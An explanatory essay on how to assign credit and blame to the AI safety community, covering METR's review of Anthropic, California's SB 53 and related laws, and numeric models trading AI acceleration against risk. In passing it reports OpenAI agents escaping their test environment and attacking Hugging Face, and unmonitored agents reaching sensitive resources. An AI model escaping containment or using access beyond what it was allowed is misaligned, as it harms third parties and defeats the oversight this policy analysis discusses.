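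The October finding doesn't apply in the same way to deliberate misuse. Amodei says that trials of how much Anthropic's models could help with biological weapons gave concerning results, and that the company has blocked possible attempts at such misuse. If the models can already give useful help, the filters are blocking a real ability, and the people who built the filters have a stronger claim to credit. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know what the blocked users could have done with other models or with a library.

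METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues, who called the review relatively lightweight, based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

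Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Benton was about to join METR when he explained why he had left Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. These ties are a good reason to doubt a reassuring verdict from METR but a weaker reason to doubt its criticisms, since friendship with Anthropic's staff would tend to make the review kinder.

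### Can safety work make companies look too safe?

Some critics think safety research inside AI companies does more harm than good. One argues that nobody can make general-purpose systems reliably safe at the rate companies are scaling them up, so the research mostly makes the systems look safe. Companies depend on investors, customers, staff and regulators, who would be more willing to restrict them if their systems seemed dangerous. By reassuring these people, the critic argues, safety researchers let the companies keep scaling.

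On this argument, safety research can be useful and still increase total risk. Suppose it reduces the risk from each new model by 10%, but reassures governments so much that companies release 20% more models of the same kind. Total risk then rises by about 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The research lowers total risk only if it leads to less than about 11% more models.

A sceptic replied that imperfect methods might work long enough for AI systems to produce important safety research, and that companies might respond better to warning signs if some of their staff took catastrophe seriously. The sceptic also doubted that investors and regulators could tell a good safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, a company would look almost as safe with a mediocre team. The sceptic added that a team that monitors dangerous capabilities could make its company look more dangerous by reporting what it finds.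 The critic answered that such a team is also good marketing, as a warning can be.

Gyges makes a similar objection to outside reviewers, and thinks presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to avoid proper oversight. That could be true even if METR's staff are honest and competent, since a government may see less need for its own inspectors if METR already reviews Anthropic.

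Whether safety work reassures people depends partly on what companies publish. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several embarrassing disclosures in Anthropic's August report, including a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to publish them. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic published an assessment of incidents involving its own models. Such disclosures help outsiders argue for stricter rules. In December, for example, Microsoft cited that year's loss-of-control incidents when it called for mandatory testing.

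## Who deserves credit for AI safety laws and government institutes?

On 29 September 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed SB 53, the first American state law written for the most powerful AI models. Encode, a small advocacy group, says it "formally sponsored and helped pass" the law. A state senator, a panel of experts, an AI company and Newsom himself can also claim a part in it. A law has a date, an author and a written record, so these claims are easier to check than a claim to have prevented a catastrophe.

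### How evaluators trace a law to its causes

Charities that pay for campaigns want to know whether they worked. They can't rerun history without the campaign, and Itad (2021), a consultancy that evaluates such work, warns that some politicians are "loath to credit outsider influence". Evaluators therefore often use process tracing, which the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group considers well suited to advocacy because advocacy is hard to measure or test by experiment.

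In process tracing, the evaluator lists rival explanations and works out what evidence to expect if each were true. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, imagine a programme that trains teachers to support girls' education, after which the girls' test scores rise. The training may have helped, or a garment factory that employed many of the girls may have closed, leaving them more time to study. If no factory closed, the factory explanation fails a "hoop test", because evidence it requires is missing. An explanation that passes a hoop test remains possible but isn't confirmed. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false. A "straw in the wind" fits several explanations about equally well, so it does little to distinguish between them.

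The reasoning follows Bayes' theorem:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) / P(evidence)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a campaign group changed a law. The group is 95% likely to claim credit in its annual report if it changed the law and 80% likely if it didn't, so reading that claim raises the probability only to 54%. Now suppose instead that a lobbyist on the losing side blames the group. If the lobbyist is 30% likely to do this when the group changed the law and 3% likely when it didn't, the probability rises from 50% to 91%.

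Contribution analysis starts from the steps by which an action was supposed to produce a result. The evaluator checks whether each step happened and looks for other influences. An actor contributed if it was an essential part of a set of causes that together were enough, or probably enough, to produce the result. This is close to the NESS test in law. Befani and Mayne combine contribution analysis with process tracing to raise or lower confidence that a programme had an effect, not to measure the effect. Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft guide, also gives campaigns "contribution scores", but these summarise the evaluator's judgement and aren't shares of the result.

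### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Encode was one of its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help draft and promote a bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required anyone training a model with 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost of over $100 million, to have safety protocols, a way to shut the model down and an outside auditor. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it.

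OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and wasn't based on evidence. He then appointed an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

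Wiener had already started on his next bill, SB 53, when the group published a draft report in March 2025. Encode (2025) was sponsoring the bill, along with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. At that point SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, two ideas also in SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition in time for its hearing, and the Senate passed this version by 37 votes to 0.

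The experts published their final report on 17 June. On 9 July Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Between July and September he cut the bill back again, dropping independent audits and whistleblower protection for contractors. He also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

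| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners drove the law | They were at work before the experts reported, and the law is about catastrophes | Encode was sponsoring SB 53 by March 2025. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, including from models that evade control |
| The expert group shaped it | New duties follow the report and match its advice | Wiener added them three weeks later, but the final law has no audits and relies on company size, against the group's advice |
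| Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models | He would sign only a bill with wider coverage | He signed a bill with the same computing threshold |
| Industry pressure weakened it | Late changes answer opponents' complaints | The Assembly committee gives this as the reason for the changes |

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it left out small models, just as SB 1047 had. That is fairly strong evidence against his stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 did add a yearly review of its thresholds, which partly meets his demand for adaptable rules. But a better explanation is that it required much less of companies. It had no shutdown requirement, and Wiener promised in his announcement on the California State Senate website that it would not impose any new liability for harm.

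The expert group clearly influenced the July changes. Encode (2025) said at the time that the changes would "codify" the group's recommendations. A sponsor is usually more believable when it credits someone else than when it credits itself, but Encode also had a tactical reason to credit the group, since Newsom would find it awkward to veto his own experts' advice. The whistleblower protection and the computing cluster did not originate with the group, because Wiener had proposed both before it existed.

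Industry pressure is the best explanation for most of the cuts. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes them to lobbying, and GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop the bill. But business groups didn't get everything they wanted. They quoted the experts' warning against judging developers by their size, but Wiener raised the size threshold instead of removing it.

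Companies also helped the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little and make it harder for rivals to save money by doing less. Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

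Public opinion is the hardest influence to trace. Supporters compared AI with social media and said that regulating social media earlier would have protected children, which suggests they thought voters cared about protecting children. The Senate's 37–0 vote on Wiener's bill is weak evidence of public support for AI safety rules, because he added most of those rules after the vote.

### What would have passed without the safety community?

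The community's share of the credit depends on who belongs to it. Of the three sponsors, Economic Security California Action cares mainly about corporate power and public computing. Encode takes money from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on extreme risks, but also from the Archewell Foundation and other donors with wider interests. The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, three of which are versions of Encode's name. At least a dozen are AI safety groups, and the rest include trade unions, parents' groups, privacy campaigners and the University of California.

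Without the safety groups, these other supporters might still have won whistleblower protection or a public computing cluster, but they would have been less likely to produce a law about models that evade human control. Most of them care more about deepfakes, bias and lost jobs, which the Assembly committee's survey of AI risks also covers but SB 53 does not address. Without the safety groups, there would also have been no SB 1047 for Newsom to veto, and so probably no expert group. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that Barnes's team had first proposed to companies.

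The safety community therefore meets the test for a contribution. It was an essential part of the combination of causes that produced this law in 2025, along with Wiener's persistence, Newsom's wish to sign something, and a result that large companies could accept.

It is less clear that California would have gone without such a law for long, because incidents changed Governor Newsom's mind after two years of campaigning had only partly persuaded him. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to plan new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists mandatory independent checks, auditors stationed inside companies, and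 kill switches among the subjects.

If California had had no law when those incidents occurred, and its legislature had responded in its 2027 session, the new law would probably have taken effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53, because California bills usually take effect the following January. A faster response could have cut the gap to one year. A reasonable guess is that the safety community brought the law forward by one to two years, if the incidents would have led to a similar one. They might not have done so without SB 1047, because officials used ideas already in it.

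A former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local a similar figure for a different question, estimating "very roughly" that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. This is an estimate of the delay caused by the veto, so it is relevant to the responsibility of Newsom and the bill's opponents. Moses expects California to pass some version of a shutdown law even without more advocacy, and repeats an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation there.

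### One law, many owners

Encode lists California's SB 53 among its "recent wins". The Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill, celebrated it as a way to hold "Big Tech" to account and invest in public computing, rather than as protection from catastrophe. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved him right and his critics wrong.

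All of them may have made a necessary contribution, as long as donors don't add the claims together.

Funders can also claim credit for SB 53, though less directly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists the biggest wins of the grant-maker, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The list credits grantees with leading the way on housing reforms in New York and California, but includes no AI law. The letter also says that, from 2015, the organisation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". If that is true, Coefficient Giving bears some responsibility for everything the field later did, including SB 53 and perhaps some of the acceleration of AI.

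People also move between the groups that claim credit. Carnegie's report on putting SB 53 into practice, by Singer and colleagues, notes that Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's experts, now works at Anthropic. Two of the report's other writers have moved to Coefficient Giving, and one to the state office that receives companies' incident reports. These moves make it harder to treat experts, companies, funders and government as separate groups, but they came after the law passed, so they don't show that Anthropic or its funders steered the experts in 2025.

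### New York, Europe, Britain and the White House

**New York and Illinois.** Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired similar laws in both states, but in New York it could have influenced only the final version. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, and Wiener didn't add comparable duties to SB 53 until July. California may well have influenced the version that New York's governor signed that December. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the final law caps them at $1 million, the same as California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which includes the audits that Wiener had given up. Encode says it helped to pass both laws.

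**The European Union.** The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so Europe would almost certainly have had an AI law without the safety community. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The community had a better chance to influence the code of practice on how companies can comply with those rules. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* says that Christoph Winter, who directs the legal research institute, advised the European AI Office on the code. This is evidence that he had access to the office, but it doesn't show that the code would have been different without him.

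**Britain.** The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the research organisation that Garfinkel directs, says some people from its training programmes joined the institute in 2025. They joined too late to have caused its founding, but they may affect what it does now. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in 2025, which suggests that its funding now depends more on national security concerns than on fear of extinction.

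**The White House.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Safety campaigners had wanted audits since SB 1047, but they are unlikely to have won Trump over by themselves. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that he had earlier drafted an order to cut funding to states with laws like SB 53. The accord came weeks after the summer's incidents and 11 days after Newsom's order. This timing is weak evidence of what caused the accord, because it would be expected whether the cause was alarm about the incidents, concern for national security or companies' preference for one national standard.

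### What the measures have done so far

Someone who helped to pass a law has reduced risk only if the law changes what companies do.

| Measure | What it requires | In force in early December 2026? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Yes, since January 2026 | Did not cover the attack on Hugging Face |
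| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No, starts January 2027 | None yet |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, starts January 2027 | None yet |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, since August 2025 | Hard to separate from companies' existing practices |
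| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing compulsory, since it mainly tests models | Running since 2023 | Depends on whether companies fix what it finds |
| White House Accord | Safety teams and outside auditors, voluntarily | First deadline is 31 December | None yet |

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 has faced a real test. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state official said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers deception by a model only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Under Wiener's late amendments, some other kinds of incident also count only if they cause actual harm. The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside investigators in, neither of which SB 53 required. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI, which had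 opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The law's other duties are also fairly light. A company must follow its own safety framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company covered by the strictest rules. Whistleblower protection now applies only to employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, a narrowing that Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Even so, companies can no longer quietly drop their promises, and they can now be fined for lying about catastrophic risk.

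Early in 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. By August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, still found it "unclear" whether any company was complying. Starting in January 2027, the state must publish an anonymized summary each year of the incidents that companies and the public report. An empty first summary could mean that nothing serious happened, the reporting threshold is too high, or companies are ignoring the law.

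## Can harm and benefit be counted by the same rule?

Judging the AI safety community overall means weighing its research, warnings and laws against its part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, several of its members argued about how to do this in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving. Capacity-building means bringing more people into a field through courses, student groups and events, and Bergal's team pays for a lot of it.

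One reader wrote that the three companies were, loosely speaking, results of earlier capacity-building. The reader thought capacity-building had "probably been strongly net negative to date" if the companies count, though it wasn't clear that they should.

Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The ideas that led people to start the companies also led many others to worry about AI. The benefits he listed included the community's long public record of concern, its altruistic motives, and its being one of the few sources people turn to when they wonder what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but he also found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was strongly negative.

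Another participant did make that claim, arguing that a world without the movement would probably have been worse off because it would be facing the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". The participant doubted that AI had sped up so much that, without the speedup, people would have had much more time to improve society.

### What symmetry requires

Habryka's rule is fair, but people who follow it can still disagree about how large each effect is, because the rule only settles which effects to include. Both sides also tend to overlook that the rule applies to warnings about AI as well as to the models themselves. Defenders who say that someone else would soon have built large language models have to ask whether someone else would soon have raised the alarm, and critics who think nobody else would have built the models so early can't assume that the warnings would have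 come anyway.

Most of the evidence that the warnings depended on the community comes from the people who funded its growth. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits some of that growth to the rise of large language models, but says the field probably wouldn't have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them for the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. Respondents named university groups most often (25%).

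Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through the same organisations, and that respondents may have been thinking of the team's grantees when they answered. The survey also mostly covered people whose careers the team considered useful, so it could easily miss people whose careers in making AI more powerful began with the same student groups. Anyone who credits the groups for the useful careers should also blame them for these.

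The same event, such as the founding of an AI company, can also count as both a benefit and a harm. Campaigners who want to stop AI development often point out that the heads of AI companies admit the danger, and those admissions carry weight because the people making them run such companies. But one critic of Anthropic argued that every additional leading company makes the race harder to end, because one more company has to stop.

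People in the community also blame each other selectively. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at Yudkowsky's institute, criticised effective altruists for supplying early money and staff to two leading AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that any such attack should start by admitting that the institute had introduced DeepMind to its funders and got Musk and Altman interested in AI. Bensinger later clarified that he thought effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, though he was very unsure.

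### How mixing definitions changes the verdict

Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective altruists and rationalists brought AGI forward by 6 months and lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Founders such as Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who belong to the community only under a broad definition, brought AGI forward by another 18 months and lowered the chance of catastrophe by another point. Neither group could have had any of these effects without the large technology companies, which supplied the chips and money and used the safeguards, and the companies would have had none of them alone. The Shapley value then gives the companies half of every effect.

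| | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | AGI 6 months sooner, risk 2 points lower | AGI 3 months sooner, risk 1 point lower |
| Broad definition | AGI 24 months sooner, risk 3 points lower | AGI 12 months sooner, risk 1.5 points lower |

If both figures come from the same cell, then under the narrow definition the community sped up AGI by 3 months for each point of risk it removed, and under the broad definition by 8 months. Marginal contributions and Shapley values give the same ratio, because the Shapley value halves both the harm and the benefit.

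A defender who mixes the cells can get a much better ratio of safety to acceleration. Taking the benefit from the broad definition's marginal contribution and the harm from the narrow definition's Shapley value gives 3 points of safety for only 3 months of acceleration. A critic who does the reverse gets 1 point for 24 months. Their ratios differ by a factor of 24, even though they agree on everything that happened.

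People who count harm and benefit by different rules rarely do so with a table in front of them. A defender of the community may say that Musk was never really a member when discussing OpenAI, but credit the community with the attention his warnings attracted. A critic may blame the community for everything OpenAI did, but say that SB 53 was really the work of a state senator.

### What is a month of delay worth?

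Even a consistent pair of figures can't produce a verdict until someone decides how many months of acceleration cancel out a point of risk. Christiano proposed a general form for this in an argument about whether safety researchers should judge their work by the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. A project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities has an infinitely good ratio. Christiano would still prefer one that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities. He suggested subtracting instead of dividing:

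net benefit = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the exchange rate between safety progress and acceleration. If we measure safety progress in percentage points of risk removed and acceleration in months, X is the number of points by which one month of delay would lower the risk. Christiano gave no value for X. He complained that he had seen no reasonable-looking rough calculations to support the community's emphasis on side effects.

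Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A speed-up of 2 months then raises the chance by 0.2 points, one of 24 months by 2.4 points, and one of 60 months by 6 points. The community has done more good than harm only if its other work lowered the risk by more than the speed-up raised it.

| Speed-up | Cost if X is 0.02 points a month | Cost if X is 0.1 | Cost if X is 0.5 |
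|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.04 points | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| 24 months | 0.48 points | 2.4 points | 12 points |
| 60 months | 1.2 points | 6 points | 30 points |

If the community's work cut the risk from 20% to 15%, that 5-point reduction would outweigh a 24-month speed-up at the middle rate, but not a 60-month one. At the highest rate, it would outweigh only the 2-month speed-up. Estimates of the speed-up range from weeks to years, and X is at least as uncertain, so someone can reach either verdict without making an error.

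In the four-cell example, a point of risk is worth 10 months when X is 0.1, so the community has a net benefit under both the narrow and broad definitions. When X is 0.2, a point is worth only 5 months, so the community still has a net benefit under the narrow definition but does net harm under the broad one.

The formula works only if the risk reduction is measured with AGI's arrival date held fixed. Someone might instead estimate that the risk is 15% in the real world and 17% in an imagined one with no safety community and a later AGI. The difference between those numbers already includes the harm from speeding up AI, so subtracting that harm again would count it twice.

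### Would people have used the extra time well?

Alexander thought that without Anthropic and the safety researchers inside other companies, the world might have gained "a couple more years", but that those years would have been pointless. In his view, the important period is between people recognizing the danger and the danger arriving. If slower progress had postponed both equally, nobody would have had more time to prepare, so X would be close to zero for the early speed-up.

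How much safety work is lost when AGI arrives a month sooner depends on whether the field grows with time or with AI progress. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If the field grows by a certain amount each year regardless of AI progress, then bringing AGI forward by a month removes the last month of preparation, when the field is largest. With 1,100 people, that is about 92 person-years of work. If people join only when they see impressive models, the world effectively loses an early month instead, which would be about 33 person-years at the field's 2022 size and very little at its 2010 size.

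Both patterns probably exist. ChatGPT clearly made more people worry about AI, which supports Alexander. But training a researcher or passing a law takes time however good the models are, and some of the community's theoretical work began long before there were language models to worry about. So X is probably above zero but lower than one would guess from the size of the field today.

X could even be negative if early progress makes later progress slower and steadier. Christiano has argued that when investment in a technology is unusually low, unused potential builds up (an "overhang"), and investment can jump suddenly once people notice it. He thought it would be significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending that is already high has less room to jump.

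*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, harshly criticizes how people used this idea. Its author recalls that people would pick whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assume that something else would hold AI back later. Safety-minded people found reasons to speed up methods, investment and public understanding, which left the supply of chips as the main remaining limit. Even that limit may not hold if AI systems can soon improve their own software without many more chips, which several safety researchers now think is possible.

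An overhang is plausible for one input at a time, when the other inputs are scarce, but it is a poor excuse for speeding up all of them. Work done early usually lets people do more later, so anyone who claims a particular speed-up was harmless should be able to name what would have slowed AI down afterwards.

### How many capabilities researchers can one safety researcher offset?

Training programmes face the same problem on a smaller scale, because some of their students end up making AI more powerful. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical trainee working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that do little to bring AGI closer, and that safety research had more easy discoveries left to make. By March 2026 a member of its team had raised the figure to about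 100.

Neither figure came with a calculation, but Christiano's formula and his rule of thumb about crowding allow one. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers, and 10% more of them would speed up progress by 3%. One more would speed it up by 0.003%, which brings AGI forward by about 0.0036 months over ten years. If X is 0.1, that adds 0.00036 points of risk. Suppose also that 1,000 safety researchers together lower the risk by 5 points over the same ten years, or 0.005 points each. One safety researcher would offset about 14 capabilities researchers.

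If safety research is also crowded, so that a new researcher adds only 30% as much as the average one, the ratio falls to about 4. Without crowding, the ratio reaches 100 only if X is about 0.014, a seventh of the assumed rate. Someone who accepts a ratio of 100 is therefore assuming that delay is worth little, that safety researchers achieve a lot, or both.

Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), proposed an opposing rule. If AGI needed another 200 units of research and a safe AGI needed 2,000, a project would be worthwhile only if it produced more than ten units of safety research for each unit of AGI research it released. In their example, a simulation of a rat's brain failed with a ratio of 6, and a mathematics paper passed with 11.

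The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about the MATS programme. About eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. If one safety researcher offsets ten capabilities researchers, the programme is 80 times better than break-even, and if one offsets 100, it is 800 times better. But if each graduate produces one unit of research, 8 to 1 is lower than the ratio Gooen and Shovelain require.

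They were describing what the whole world must achieve, which is too strict a test for a single project. Suppose everyone else produces 10 units of safety research and 20 units of AGI research a year, and AGI arrives in 10 years, with 100 units of safety research done. A project that adds 8 units of safety research and 1 of AGI research makes AGI arrive after 9.95 years, with 107.5 units of safety research done. The world is still far short of the 2,000 units it needs, but closer than it would have been without the project. By this reasoning, a project helps if its ratio of safety to AGI research is higher than everyone else's, which here is 1 to 2.

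That test can be too lenient. If anything less than 2,000 units is useless, the extra 7.5 units achieve nothing, while the 18 lost days might have helped diplomats finish a treaty. One critic of such ratios pointed out that 100 capabilities researchers could cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers found a plan that worked. A better ratio reduces the risk only if the extra safety work has some chance of being enough.

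It also matters what graduates would have done without the programme. MATS says that most of its trainees would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical one is already a graduate student in a technical subject. That lowers its share of the blame for those who go into capabilities. But some of its safety researchers would also have gone into safety without help. One of Bergal's colleagues, who had benefited from a fellowship and a career grant, thought he would probably have ended up in AI policy without them, but later.

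### Why the past doesn't decide the next grant

Suppose the community's work has raised the risk by 2 points overall. A donor is considering funding a course that would produce 20 safety researchers and 2 capabilities researchers who would otherwise have worked outside AI. With the invented figures above, including crowding, the course would lower the risk by about 0.03 points and raise it by less than 0.001. The 2 points are irrelevant to this decision, because refusing the grant wouldn't undo the founding of OpenAI. For the same reason, a good record wouldn't justify a grant likely to do harm.

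Conditions have also changed, and one more recruit now probably speeds up AI much less than an early backer of DeepMind could have. Bergal and Habryka also agree that projects differ greatly in ways the total does not show. Bergal thinks the groups working on catastrophic risk have done far more good than harm, even allowing for Bankman-Fried, but advises sceptics to judge each project separately. Habryka expects some capacity-building to be extremely good for the world and some to be extremely bad. He asks whether a project puts people where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

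History is still useful as evidence about judgement. *What just happened?* declines to say whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, because that would take more calculation than anyone can do reliably, but it says confidently that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power. These positions are consistent as long as people are judged by what they said they would do. Alignment researchers said they would advance safety faster than capabilities, and it is easier to check whether they did than whether the world is better off.

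The essay also has a warning for anyone considering a job at a frontier lab. It suggests that the team behind ChatGPT probably justified the launch by saying that someone else would have done it, but the people most likely to have done it were also safety-minded researchers making the same excuse for their own work. An applicant who plans to use that excuse should find out who the other candidates are. If they are friends with the same worries, the whole group could agree to turn the job down.
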